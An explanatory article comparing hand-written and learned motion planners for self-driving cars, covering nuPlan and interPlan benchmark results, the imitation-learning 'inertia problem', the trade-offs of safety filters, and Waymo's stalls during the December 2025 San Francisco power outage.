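Even plain IDM beat every planner trained on human driving. A version of PDM-Closed with a learned forecast of the car's later positions also won that year's nuPlan competition, but the forecast hardly affected how the car drove.

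PDM-Closed's score of 92 doesn't mean that it drives better than a person, even though the replay of human driving scored 80 in reactive traffic. The human had driven sensibly among the people who were there, but the simulated vehicles behaved differently, so the same drive no longer suited the traffic.

Open-loop tests would have almost reversed the ranking. When Dauner and colleagues cut IDM's maximum acceleration from 1 m/s² to 0.1 m/s², its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, while its reactive closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54. Open-loop tests only compare the car's positions with a human driver's, so a car that barely pulls away can score as more human-like.

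PDM-Closed chooses trajectories with a close copy of nuPlan's own scoring function, an obvious advantage that may not explain much of its lead. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) tested a textbook planner with its own cost function. The planner scored 90.4 in the reactive test, although an automatic search had tuned its weights on other nuPlan scenarios.

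### When something blocks the lane

Because PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) took its near-perfect score as a sign that nuPlan mostly tests basic driving. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, they examined the 51 Val14 scenarios in which it scored below 60. Twenty had simulation faults, such as a car that starts off the road or an obstacle that appears from nowhere. In eight more, the simulated traffic did something unrealistically dangerous. None of the 51 required the car to negotiate a lane change with other drivers.

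The researchers therefore built interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenarios based on nuPlan recordings. They added parked vehicles, roadworks, crashed cars and jaywalkers, or moved the destination so that the car has to change lanes. A planner that gets stuck in front of an obstacle scores zero. They switched off the penalty for driving against traffic in scenarios where the car has to use the oncoming lane.

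PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 on Val14 to 42 on interPlan. That was still the best result among the existing planners, and the best learned ones scored 25. Ten of the scenarios resemble the van example, in that the car can pass a parked vehicle only by using the oncoming lane. PDM-Closed averaged 9 on these because it got past in only one, which had no oncoming traffic. PDM-Open, a learned planner that ignores other vehicles, also got past in that scenario, but by accident, when it failed to follow a bend.

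The 30 lane-change scenarios come closer to the fair test, because Hallgarten and colleagues report progress and collisions separately.

| Planner | Reached the goal lane | Avoided collisions |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (hand-written) | 0% | 100% |
| IDM with a lane-change rule (hand-written) | 52% | 80% |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 40% | 43% |
| DTPP (learned cost) | 33% | 93% |
| GameFormer (learned) | 30% | 87% |
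| Urban Driver (learned) | 30% | 47% |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 17% | 67% |

DTPP, whose cost function Huang and colleagues learned from driving data, has the best balance of progress and collision avoidance among the learned planners. It reached the goal lane about as often as GameFormer and Urban Driver, with fewer collisions. No hand-written planner in the table has a similar collision rate, so we can't tell whether DTPP's learned cost is better than a hand-written one that can also change lanes. The hand-written lane-change rule got further than any learned planner and collided in a fifth of the scenarios, sometimes because it wrongly assumed that a car approaching from behind would brake.

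PDM-Closed never attempted the manoeuvre in these scenarios and so never reached the goal lane, but it still got a better combined score: 62, while DTPP scored between 34 and 40.

Hand-written planners do not inevitably get stuck. RAD, a rule-based planner described in *RAD-LAD* (2026), scored 80.5 on nuPlan scenarios that researchers had selected because PDM-Closed did badly in them. It beat PDM-Closed by 5.3 points, which *RAD-LAD* attributes to RAD's ability to change lanes and replan its route. PDM-Closed got stuck because none of its candidate trajectories would get it out, so no change to its cost function would have helped.

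Hallgarten and colleagues instead tried to supply the missing manoeuvre by letting a language model choose among actions such as overtaking, changing lanes or waiting, which PDM-Closed then carried out. With a small Llama model, the interPlan score rose from 42 to 53, and the car reached the goal lane in 43% of the lane-change scenarios. It also collided in 13% of them, while PDM-Closed alone had no collisions. The model sometimes alternated between overtaking and waiting until the car was stuck behind the obstacle anyway.

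### The leading scores in 2025 and 2026

Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) collected recent results in *Mosaic* and added their own planner, which runs PDM-Closed and a partly learned planner side by side and picks the better trajectory at each step. The figure for CaRL, which was trained with reinforcement learning, comes from Look.

| Planner | Type | Val14, reactive | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
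| Diffusion Planner | Learned from recordings | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Learned from recordings | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| CaRL | Learned by RL | 90.6 | not reported |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| FlowDrive\* | FlowDrive with rule-based selection | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned by RL | 93.8 | not reported |
| Mosaic | FlowDrive\* and PDM-Closed combined | 94.2 | 54.1 |

In reactive traffic, planners that learned only from recordings still score below PDM-Closed. Those that beat it either combine learning with rules or learned by RL, and they lead by about two points at most. *ExecDiffuser* (2026), a newer diffusion planner, averages 85.6 over six nuPlan tests, compared with 84.5 for PDM-Closed. But in two of the reactive tests its scores work out to about 87.1 and 74.6, below PDM-Closed's 92.1 and 75.2, so its lead comes from the other four tests.

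Planners that learned from recordings do not have the fewest collisions either. Le Large and colleagues counted 25 at-fault collisions for PDM-Closed on Val14, or 2.2% of scenarios. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) reports a collision score of 93.0 out of 100 for Diffusion Planner on the same benchmark, which means at-fault collisions in at least 7% of scenarios.

FlowDrive\* and PDM-Closed both had 25 collisions on Val14, so they are the closest available comparison at equal risk. FlowDrive\* scored 93.0 there, against 92.2 for PDM-Closed in the same researchers' own run, but the difference could come from progress, comfort or any other part of the average. The gap was larger in interPlan's blocked-lane scenarios, where FlowDrive\* scored 27 to PDM-Closed's 9 for overtaking a parked vehicle and 82 to 74 for edging round one. It did worse at lane changes in dense traffic, scoring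 39 to 62. This is some evidence that a partly learned planner can get past more obstacles without crashing more in ordinary traffic. The evidence is weak because each type of interPlan scenario has only ten examples, the equal collision counts come from Val14 rather than interPlan, and FlowDrive\* uses rules to make its final choice.

Mosaic, which combines PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\*, had only 16 collisions on Val14 using a stricter collision check. With the same check, PDM-Closed alone had 17 and FlowDrive\* alone had 15, so combining the planners does not explain the low count. Without any check, the combination had 40 collisions but scored 92.8, higher than PDM-Closed, which had 25 collisions. A planner can therefore get a higher nuPlan score while colliding much more often.

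Collision counts this low are also weak evidence of which of the best planners is safest. Le Large and colleagues reviewed Mosaic's 16 collisions and found that no planner could have avoided ten of them, because the car started in or just before a crash or ran into an unstable or phantom detection. The other vehicle was at fault in two more.

Training a learned planner to be safer can reduce progress, just as raising a safety weight in a hand-written cost function does. In *Learning to Explain While Planning*, rule alignment improved Diffusion Planner's collision score from 87.0 to 92.1 in hard reactive scenarios but lowered its progress score from 92.7 to 90.1, and the overall score rose by 1.7 points. On Val14, the collision score rose by only 1.0 and the progress score fell by 1.7, so the overall score fell.

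Scores from different papers can also be hard to compare. Diffusion Planner scores 24.7 on interPlan in the table above, but *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports 52.9.

### Different planners, same detections

All the nuPlan results assume perfect perception, which might favour hand-written planners because they depend on exact object positions. Look tested this with UniAD, the planner that learned from five kinds of 3D label. UniAD detects objects and forecasts their movements before it plans, so Look kept those stages and replaced only the planning stage with each of 16 textbook planners. The test used HUGSIM, a simulator that rebuilds real drives as camera images and inserts extra cars into them. HUGSIM scores each planner from 0 to 100 by multiplying the share of the route completed by a rating for safety and comfort.

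UniAD's planner scored 32.0. Nine of the 16 textbook planners scored higher, and the best scored 41.8. All 16 collided less often per step, but 14 of them also covered less of the route, so their lower collision rates may only reflect slower driving. The two best covered more of the route and still collided less per step, so they can be compared with UniAD's planner without first matching collision rates.

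The best planner pulled away more slowly than UniAD's, reaching 2.2 metres per second after one second compared with 3.5. Look checked whether this explained the result and found that the gain was smallest (4.0 points) in scenarios where the textbook planner was much slower and largest (14.6 points) where the two speeds were similar.

In the 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit the car 31 times and the best textbook planner hit it 13 times. The textbook planner uses a hand-written rule to tell obstacles from queued traffic. It steers round a stopped vehicle unless the vehicle is centred in the lane and facing along it, because such a vehicle might only be waiting in traffic. A second stage then decides whether to follow, wait or move aside. This exception would also cover a delivery van parked squarely in the lane.

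These results are evidence against UniAD's planner more than against learning in general. UniAD dates from 2023, and a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. HUGSIM doesn't penalize using the oncoming lane, so going round an obstacle has fewer drawbacks there than on a road.

### Adding practice to imitation

In *ChauffeurNet*, Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a planner on 30 million examples of human driving and found that imitation alone was not enough to handle complex situations. They altered some examples to put the car off course, which gave the network collisions and departures from the road to learn from. They also added penalties for these events and a term that encouraged progress. The resulting planner drove a real car, but the researchers had written the extra terms by hand.

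Four years later, *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) described a policy that Waymo's team trained with imitation and RL, using simple rewards and more than 100,000 miles of city driving. The team grouped the test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy groups, which resembled most of its training data. In the hardest group, the combined policy had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone. That is a large gain in reliability, but a count of failures doesn't show whether the car also waited less.

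Self-play uses no human driving data. Every car in the simulation runs the same policy, so the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. The largest demonstration is GIGAFLOW, from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025). It scored 93.8 on Val14 without training on any nuPlan data. It drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures from the road) in a long simulation among copies of itself, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026).

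According to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), American drivers have about one police-reported crash every 800,000 kilometres, while a different count for San Francisco gives one crash every 24,800 kilometres. GIGAFLOW appears far safer than human drivers by these figures, but its test was easier than driving in San Francisco because the other simulated road users had all learned the same habits. GIGAFLOW also trained entirely on synthetic maps, with vehicles that all handled alike, according to *TerraZero* (2026).

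GIGAFLOW used a hand-written reward, so its results show that a hand-written objective can produce capable driving when a policy trains on it for long enough. They are not evidence for learned objectives. They also fit the findings of Knox and colleagues, who criticised particular rewards rather than writing rewards by hand.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW's approach with public software, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting policies fell short of GIGAFLOW's performance, but reward conditioning did work. In this method, the network receives the reward's weights as an input and learns a different driving style for each setting. An engineer could compare such a network fairly with another planner by changing one weight until their collision rates matched, then comparing progress.

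*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to planners that drive from camera images and reports that the driving transfers to real-world images after light adaptation. Look lists this planner at 40.0 on HUGSIM, just below the best textbook planner's 41.8, but the two results come from different versions of the test.

### How imitation teaches a car to stay stopped

A learned planner can freeze even when there is no danger, because it has learned to stay stopped whenever its speed is zero. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light, and the recording stores ten moments per second. In 299 of the resulting 300 examples, the car is still stationary a tenth of a second later. A network that ignored the light and always predicted that a stopped car stays stopped would be right 99.7% of the time.

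Once such a car stops for any reason, its speed is zero, so the network's most likely prediction is that it will stay stopped. The car then stays where it is, which leads to the same prediction again. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues described this "inertia problem" in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). An open-loop test would barely detect it, because the recorded car starts moving again whatever the network predicts.

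Results from nuPlan fit this explanation. Dauner and colleagues found that a simple network given only the car's current motion had a closed-loop score of 51 in reactive traffic. Adding the previous two seconds of motion raised its open-loop score slightly but lowered its closed-loop score to 38. PlanCNN, the best learned planner in their comparison, received no information about the car's own motion, which they suggest may have helped. They do not say how much of the simple network's drop came from stalling rather than drifting off the road. On interPlan, though, Hallgarten and colleagues observed that GC-PGP often stopped and got stuck in the lane-change scenarios.

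More recordings of the same kind will not fix the problem, since they contain the same long waits. One possible fix is the progress term in *ChauffeurNet*. Another is RL with a reward that favours progress, because a car that stays stopped in simulation then collects less reward.

### A safer planner that hesitates at junctions

A learned planner can also be cautious in the ordinary sense. In *ConsistencyPlanner*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a planner on 487,002 recorded scenarios and tested it on 44,096 more. Each scenario lasted eight seconds, and the other vehicles followed the IDM formula. The planner uses a "consistency model", which generates a plan from random noise in a single step. This took 15 milliseconds in their tests, compared with 122 for a diffusion model, which needs several steps.

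| Planner | Left the road | Collided | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConsistencyPlanner | 2.09% | 2.77% | 93.7% |
| PlanT | 2.29% | 3.08% | 95.4% |
| LatentDriver | 2.33% | 3.17% | 99.6% |
| EasyChauffeur (RL) | 3.95% | 4.72% | 98.3% |

ConsistencyPlanner had the fewest collisions of the four planners and made the least progress. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to conservative driving, particularly at intersections, and intend to guide the planner towards progress when it generates a trajectory.

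Whether this is over-caution depends on how much safety the planner gained for the lost progress. ConsistencyPlanner made about 6 points less progress than LatentDriver and had 13% fewer collisions, or roughly 176 fewer over the whole test. Many passengers would accept that trade. But the averages don't show whether the hesitation at intersections prevented those collisions. If the planner avoided them by steering better elsewhere, it could go sooner at intersections and be just as safe. Counting collisions and lost progress separately for intersections would help settle this.

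The difference from PlanT is less certain, because the gap is only 1.7 points and PlanT's progress varied by about 1 point between training runs. All four planners also received a route taken from the path the human drove. If the human went round a van, the route did too, and the planner only had to choose when to follow it.

### Would the oncoming driver brake?

To pass the van, the car may need an oncoming driver to slow down. In nuPlan's reactive traffic, the simulated driver brakes as soon as the car enters the oncoming lane. A planner that pulls out too close in front of another driver once a day will have no collisions as long as every simulated driver brakes in time, but it would crash about every ten days if one real driver in ten failed to brake.

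In the non-reactive version, an oncoming driver never brakes for the planner's car. Dauner and colleagues call this traffic excessively aggressive and reactive traffic unrealistically passive. Pedestrians follow their recorded paths in both versions, so nuPlan cannot be used to test whether they would wait for the car or step out because it always stops.

A recording can also penalise progress directly. If the planner drives faster than the human did, it reaches places that the original car's sensors had not yet seen, and objects can appear suddenly in front of it.

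Hallgarten and colleagues partly addressed this by making some simulated drivers assertive, meaning they react only once the planner's car has fully entered their lane. This tests a planner against two kinds of driver instead of one. The researchers wanted variety and did not claim to reproduce real traffic, and the proportion of each kind of driver on a given street is still a guess.

Self-play replaces the formula with a learned driver, but that driver is not necessarily more humanlike. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained this way may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Two copies of one policy can learn a convention for who goes first at a narrow gap that works every time they meet, but a human driver has never learned it. The crowd robots had the same difficulty, since policies that did well among simulated pedestrians passed too close to recorded ones.

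The tests are also too short to show the worst cases of over-caution. In a 15-second scenario, a car that would wait behind the van for ten minutes looks the same as one that would pass it after 20 seconds.

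## Can a safety filter make a learned objective safe without bringing back the caution?

A learned planner may get past the van more often than a hand-written one, but it also has to stop when the road really is blocked. Some learned planners fail to stop even after detecting the obstacle. Engineers therefore add a safety filter, which *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines as an automated process that monitors the vehicle continuously and changes an action only when that action would compromise future safety. The filter may still step in so often that the car drives as timidly as it would with a hand-written planner.

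### A model that detects the obstacle but does not brake

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that takes in camera images, reasons in words and then generates a trajectory. They placed stationary obstacles 8 to 30 metres ahead of the car in the CARLA simulator and compared each scene with the same scene without the obstacle. At the first six sites, 58.1% of the model's trajectories ran into the space the obstacle occupied. At six new sites with a different layout and appearance, 65.0% did.

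A simple classifier reading the model's internal visual data could tell almost perfectly whether an obstacle was there, but the model's plans depended mostly on the car's recent speed. In 273 real scenes with a stationary object ahead, the distance the model planned to travel had a correlation of 0.65 with the car's speed and 0.01 with the distance to the object. Most of those objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, so this alone doesn't prove a fault. A simulated test gives stronger evidence. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead sideways across the lane, the share of the model's written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, yet the planned distance changed by only 0.4 metres. The reliance on current speed that can keep a stopped car from starting can evidently also keep a moving car from stopping.

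Cercola and colleagues then tested whether the model could brake if they forced its plans to respond to the obstacle. Alpamayo starts with a random trajectory and refines it in small steps. The researchers added a correction to each step:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt v(xₖ) − η ∇E(xₖ)

Here xₖ is the unfinished trajectory after k steps, Δt is the step size, and v(xₖ) is the model's adjustment. E is a penalty that grows as the trajectory runs further past a safe stopping point, ∇E is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, and η sets the strength of the correction. The stopping point is short of the obstacle, to leave room for the front of the car and a fixed buffer. The model itself stayed unchanged.

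With the correction, intrusions fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the first sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. All the remaining intrusions at the first sites happened when an obstacle was 8 metres away, too close for the car to stop. In closed-loop tests where a vehicle ahead came to a halt, the car had to brake in 24 scenes. The original model hit the vehicle in 13 of them, and the corrected model hit it in none.

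These results depended on ideal information, because the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position and size. In the closed-loop test, they also kept the correction switched on throughout. They call this an "oracle experiment, not a deployable method". The experiment shows that the model can produce a braking plan when given the right stopping point, but not how often a real system would brake unnecessarily. The corrected car also kept a median of 18 metres from the stopped vehicle, a large gap for city traffic.

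A version that estimated the obstacle's position from the model's own visual data cut intrusions at the new sites to 11.7%. It did not shorten the plans on clear roads there, although the test had only 12 clear scenes. It failed when the researchers moved it to another simulator. Even after retraining, its detector was better at telling vehicles from empty road than stopped vehicles from moving ones, so a car using it might brake needlessly in ordinary traffic. In a separate test, a visual detector caught 71% of hazards and signaled a stop in 11% of ordinary scenes. Adding the model's written reasoning raised these figures to 87% and 18%.

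### Replacing an unsafe plan

In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) describe a filter that worked on a real car. At Toyota's self-driving division, they trained a neural network to imitate 300 hours of expert driving and added a hand-written "fallback layer" to check its plans. The layer rejects a plan that exceeds the car's physical limits, breaks certain traffic rules, leaves the road or overlaps with another road user's predicted position. It also enforces minimum distances and times to collision.

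When a plan fails a check, the layer generates simple alternatives that hold a speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop. It then picks the safe one closest to the rejected plan. The alternatives all follow the lane, so if a plan to pass the van is rejected, the car will probably wait behind the van.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Learned planner alone | With the fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
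| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

"Passive driving" means the car was more than 5 metres per second slower than the recorded human driver and had fallen behind that driver's position. Per 1,000 miles, the safety layer removed about 87 collisions and added about 63 passive events. Most passengers would accept that, but some of the added passive events were probably unnecessary, since a human had driven the same scenes much faster. Vitelli and colleagues call the increase a necessary trade-off but also suggest making the layer less conservative.

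The learned planner accounted for most of the passivity, so removing the filter would not have made this car drive like a person. Without the filter, the planner had 214 passive events per 1,000 miles, and adding training data eventually stopped reducing that number. Vitelli and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of imitation learning, in which the network learns misleading cues from recordings.

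The team then drove more than 150 miles in central San Francisco with safety drivers. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. This is one of the few intervention rates from a public road, but Vitelli and colleagues do not say how many of the interventions were necessary or how much time they added to the journeys. The simulated collision rate remained high, at one every 350 kilometres, although it counted any approach within 5 centimetres of an obstacle or the edge of the road as a collision.

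### Removing unsafe plans before scoring them

DriveIRL, the Las Vegas planner that Phan-Minh and colleagues trained with IRL, applies its filter earlier, deleting unsafe candidates before using the learned objective to choose among the rest. Deleting a candidate therefore doesn't force the car into an emergency manoeuvre if a safe one remains.

The filter simulates the car following a candidate trajectory for one second and then braking at 2.5 m/s², while the vehicle ahead brakes at 3.5 m/s² from the start. The candidate passes if the gap never falls below 1.5 metres. A trajectory that would hit the van in five seconds can pass if the car could brake in time after the first second. The filter therefore doesn't reject a plan because of a distant danger that the car will have several chances to avoid.

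How cautious the filter is still depends on the assumptions built into it. For two cars travelling at 50 km/h, its rule requires a gap of about 31 metres, which allows for the time the brakes take to build up. If the rule were set for a vehicle ahead that could brake at 8 m/s², the gap would rise to about 47 metres.

In 3,000 simulated scenarios, the filter lowered the collision rate from 0.3% to 0.1%, but that is a drop from only about nine crashes to three. It also lowered tailgating from 1.7% to 0.6%, while the progress score fell slightly, from 0.986 to 0.971. This planner never tries to go round a stopped van, so the test does not show whether the filter would prevent that manoeuvre.

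Phan-Minh and colleagues also drove the planner in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the test rules required it. This is weak evidence for the filter, because at the first run's rate of two takeovers for undesired behaviour in 8.8 miles, the chance of seeing none in 6.9 miles is about one in five.

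Their main results do not show how often the filter changed the car's choice. The filter deletes trajectories before the learned objective scores them, so to measure this, the team would also have to score the deleted trajectories and count how often one of them would have scored best.

### Learning the constraints from human driving

In *How To Not Drive*, Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021) keep a simple hand-written cost function and learn the constraints. They argue that a fixed constraint, such as a minimum gap for passing a parked vehicle, works on most roads but can leave a planner with no solution on a narrow one.

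Training starts with no learned constraints. For each recorded scene, the planner picks the lowest-cost trajectory from 91 options, which combine seven positions across the road with 13 speeds. A second network estimates how closely each moment of that plan resembles human driving. Training labels a moment as forbidden if the resemblance is too low, and labels what the human did as allowed. The constraint network learns from these labels, the planner chooses again under the new constraints, and the cycle repeats.

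On recordings from a Los Angeles motorway, 0.5% of the resulting plans led to a collision and 0.3% left the road. In another 1.6% of cases, the constraints ruled out all 91 trajectories, although the recorded driver had been able to continue. The available speeds included zero, so the constraints ruled out stopping too. Rezaee and Yadmellat acknowledge that the learned constraints were rather restrictive.

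The method can treat rare behaviour as dangerous. If few drivers in the recordings cross the centre line, the network may rule out crossing it to pass the van even when the oncoming lane is empty. The test covered only one plan at a time, and the other cars didn't react to the planner's car, so it doesn't show how long the planner would keep refusing to pass. Rezaee and Yadmellat also give no results for hand-written constraints on the same recordings, so it isn't clear whether learning reduced the number of refusals.

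### Starting from the hand-written cost

Another approach uses the hand-written cost only as a starting point. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, first trained a network to reproduce a hand-made cost map, then refined it with IRL on the golf-cart recordings from Milton Keynes. A recorded drive gives information mainly about the ground near its path, while the hand-made map gives the network a cost for every cell, including stairs and other places where nobody drove.

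| Cost map | Distance from human paths (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Hand-made | 0.286 |
| Learned from driving alone | 0.218 |
| Trained on the hand-made map, then on driving | 0.182 |

The refined network rejected paths that led to collisions almost as reliably as the hand-made map, and it accepted far more of the drivable ones. The hand-made map's height rule could block a gentle slope or an underpass and accept a flight of stairs. In the examples Wulfmeier and colleagues show, the refined network accepted the slope and rejected the stairs.

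This method has no separate filter that could override the learned cost, so it also lacks a filter's protection. Refinement can change anything the network learned from the hand-made map, including the parts that were right. Like the earlier golf-cart tests, these tests used recordings, so they cannot show whether the cart would have stalled less often on a real journey.

### Safety distances in the reward

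Engineers can also put safety distances in the reward, as *Balancing Progress and Safety* does with its RSS-based risk term. The penalty for following another vehicle, counting only the gap along the road, is

penalty = [(gap / recommended gap)⁴ + 1]⁻⁴

The penalty for being too close is 1 when the vehicles touch, 0.78 at half the recommended gap and 0.06 at the full gap. It has a weight of 0.5 in the reward, while driving at top speed earns up to 1 for progress. At half the recommended gap, the car therefore loses about 0.39 and can still gain more than that by moving, whereas a hard filter based on the same distance would make it brake.

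The researchers trained an RL policy with and without the risk term and tested both at simulated junctions.

| Traffic density | Collisions, without → with | Left the road, without → with | Share of route covered, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 72% → 79% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 60% → 71% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 52% → 63% |

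The collision rate fell by 21 percentage points on average, but some collisions were replaced by departures from the road. In the densest traffic, collisions fell by 23.9 points while departures rose by 12.8, so the combined failure rate fell by only 11.1 points.

The policy could have made the extra progress by crashing less, without becoming less cautious, because a trip ended as soon as the car crashed. In the densest traffic, its average speed fell slightly, from 2.91 to 2.78 metres per second. Fewer than 2% of trips ran out of time with either reward, which suggests that neither policy stalled much. There is no intervention rate because nothing overrides the policy.

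### Counting interventions and lost progress

A safety filter can disrupt a manoeuvre even if it rarely rejects safe plans. Suppose passing a van takes six seconds and the planner replans ten times a second. If the filter wrongly rejects 2% of safe plans, independently each time, the car has a 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰) of passing without interruption. In practice, wrong rejections tend to cluster, which makes an uninterrupted pass more likely, but even one could stop the car in the oncoming lane.

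Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, compared safety filters for a planner that steered a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. Each filter checked the planned pushes and braked if it classified them as unsafe. The researchers set each filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2% of dangerous actions in recorded data, then counted the safe actions it rejected.

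| Source of the filter's information | Safe actions refused | Runs with any braking | Runs that stalled | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | none | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| The planner's internal data | 30% | 79% | 61% | 39% |
| The same kind of data, trained with safety labels | 32% | 81% | 68% | 32% |
| A separate network trained for safety | 16% | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| The exact positions of ball and block | 26% | 50% | 22% | 74% |

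The filters differed mainly in whether they could distinguish a safe push from the same push with the block in the way. The planner's camera images showed the block, but its internal data had not kept the block's position, so a filter using those data had to reject both pushes to stay near the 2% limit. The separate network had learned to keep the position. A filter can therefore be too cautious because its input is poor, just as a planner can be too cautious because its predictions are poor.

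The separate network's filter braked at least once in more than half the runs, yet the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter. Counting interventions alone would have made the filter look obstructive. Collisions with the walls or the block ended 48% of runs without a filter and 7% with this one. However, 6% of runs with this filter ended against a wall, compared with 1% or fewer for the two filters that stalled most.

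Stricter limits on how many dangerous actions could get through made every filter more cautious. When Mootz and colleagues set the limit at 0.2%, the filter using the planner's data refused 67% of safe actions and the filter using the separate network refused 28%. At a limit of 10%, they refused about 10% and 7%. Tests on roads lack this kind of comparison. But the experiment used only one maze and one planner, and a ball in a maze, unlike a car, can brake almost anywhere without being hit from behind.

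Filters based on learned reachability are meant to avoid unnecessary interventions by acting only when the vehicle nears the boundary beyond which it can no longer escape danger. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains that a controller is too conservative if it never lets its safety margin shrink, even when plenty remains. In *ConDR* (2026), a network learned this boundary for simulated aircraft and drones. The resulting filter had the lowest collision rates in the comparison without intervening more often than other filters. However, the vehicles mostly flew straight ahead with no destination, so the test did not measure lost progress.

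A safety filter can work as designed and still intervene when no crash was coming. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) notes that the condition its drone filter enforces is sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. To find the needless interventions, researchers would have to replay each one in simulation with the filter off, and the result would still depend on how the simulated road users reacted.

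### Making the planner and filter work together

A hand-written layer can also help the car make progress. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adds a layer that adjusts a learned planner's trajectory. On 220 simulated routes, the layer raised the share of the route completed by 15.8 percentage points and cut collisions from 117 to 97. Its cost function includes a reward for progress. In a test on 36 routes, removing that reward cut collisions from 10 to 2 but lowered route completion from 75.2% to 57.6%. Someone therefore still has to set the weight on progress by hand, even when the original planner is learned.

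Interventions can be milder when the learned system and the safety layer share information. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the learned system sends lane positions to the safety layer, which can then identify obstacles outside the car's lane and often releases the throttle instead of making an emergency stop. The safety layer can also warn the planner about an obstacle before braking becomes necessary. With this warning, the car completed 29 of 39 nuPlan runs, sometimes by changing lanes early. In a similar CARLA test, every run ended early because the planner responded too late or not at all.

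The planner can also train with the filter in place. In the drone experiment, a policy trained this way kept moving through a narrow bend, whereas the drone stopped there when the researchers added the filter only after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports that a simulated drifting car needed heavy corrections early in training and fewer later, as its policy learned to choose steering that the filter would leave unchanged.

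Training the planner with the filter reduces the conflict between them, but the planner may come to depend on the filter. The drone's filter still had to correct insufficient braking before a turn, even though the policy had trained with it. A low intervention rate can also be misleading after such training. If the filter forbids crossing the centre line, the car may stop trying to pass the van, and the rate may fall to zero while the car waits behind it.

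## What have robotaxis on public roads shown about caution and safety?

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has had both kinds of failure. Its cars have stopped at junctions they could have crossed and have driven into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Waymo runs by far the largest American robotaxi service, with about 4,500 cars and half a million trips a week in late 2026, so its failures are the best documented.

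When a software fault makes its cars unsafe, Waymo files a recall report with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but a car that waits too long rarely leads to a recall. The public learns about stalls mostly from journalists, videos and city records, which will include a blocked fire engine but not an unnecessary 20-second wait at a junction.

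### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Some Waymo cars stopped before the dark junctions with their hazard lights blinking (Fortune, 2025), and others stopped in the middle, where drivers had to swerve around them. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo blamed the city's gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of dead signals.

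Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm its choice before it goes. According to the company's statement in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), so many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

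A small increase in requests for remote help can cause long waits. Suppose ten remote workers each need a minute per request, so they can answer 600 an hour. If 500 requests arrive each hour, most cars wait very little. If 700 arrive, 100 are unanswered after the first hour, and the next car to request help waits ten minutes. While it waits, it may block other robotaxis, which then request help too. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles every car separately.

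Waymo set up the confirmation process during its early deployment. A test of one car at one dark junction would probably have shown a delay of a few seconds, which is acceptable for an extra check. The long stops appeared only when a large fleet had the same problem on the same evening.

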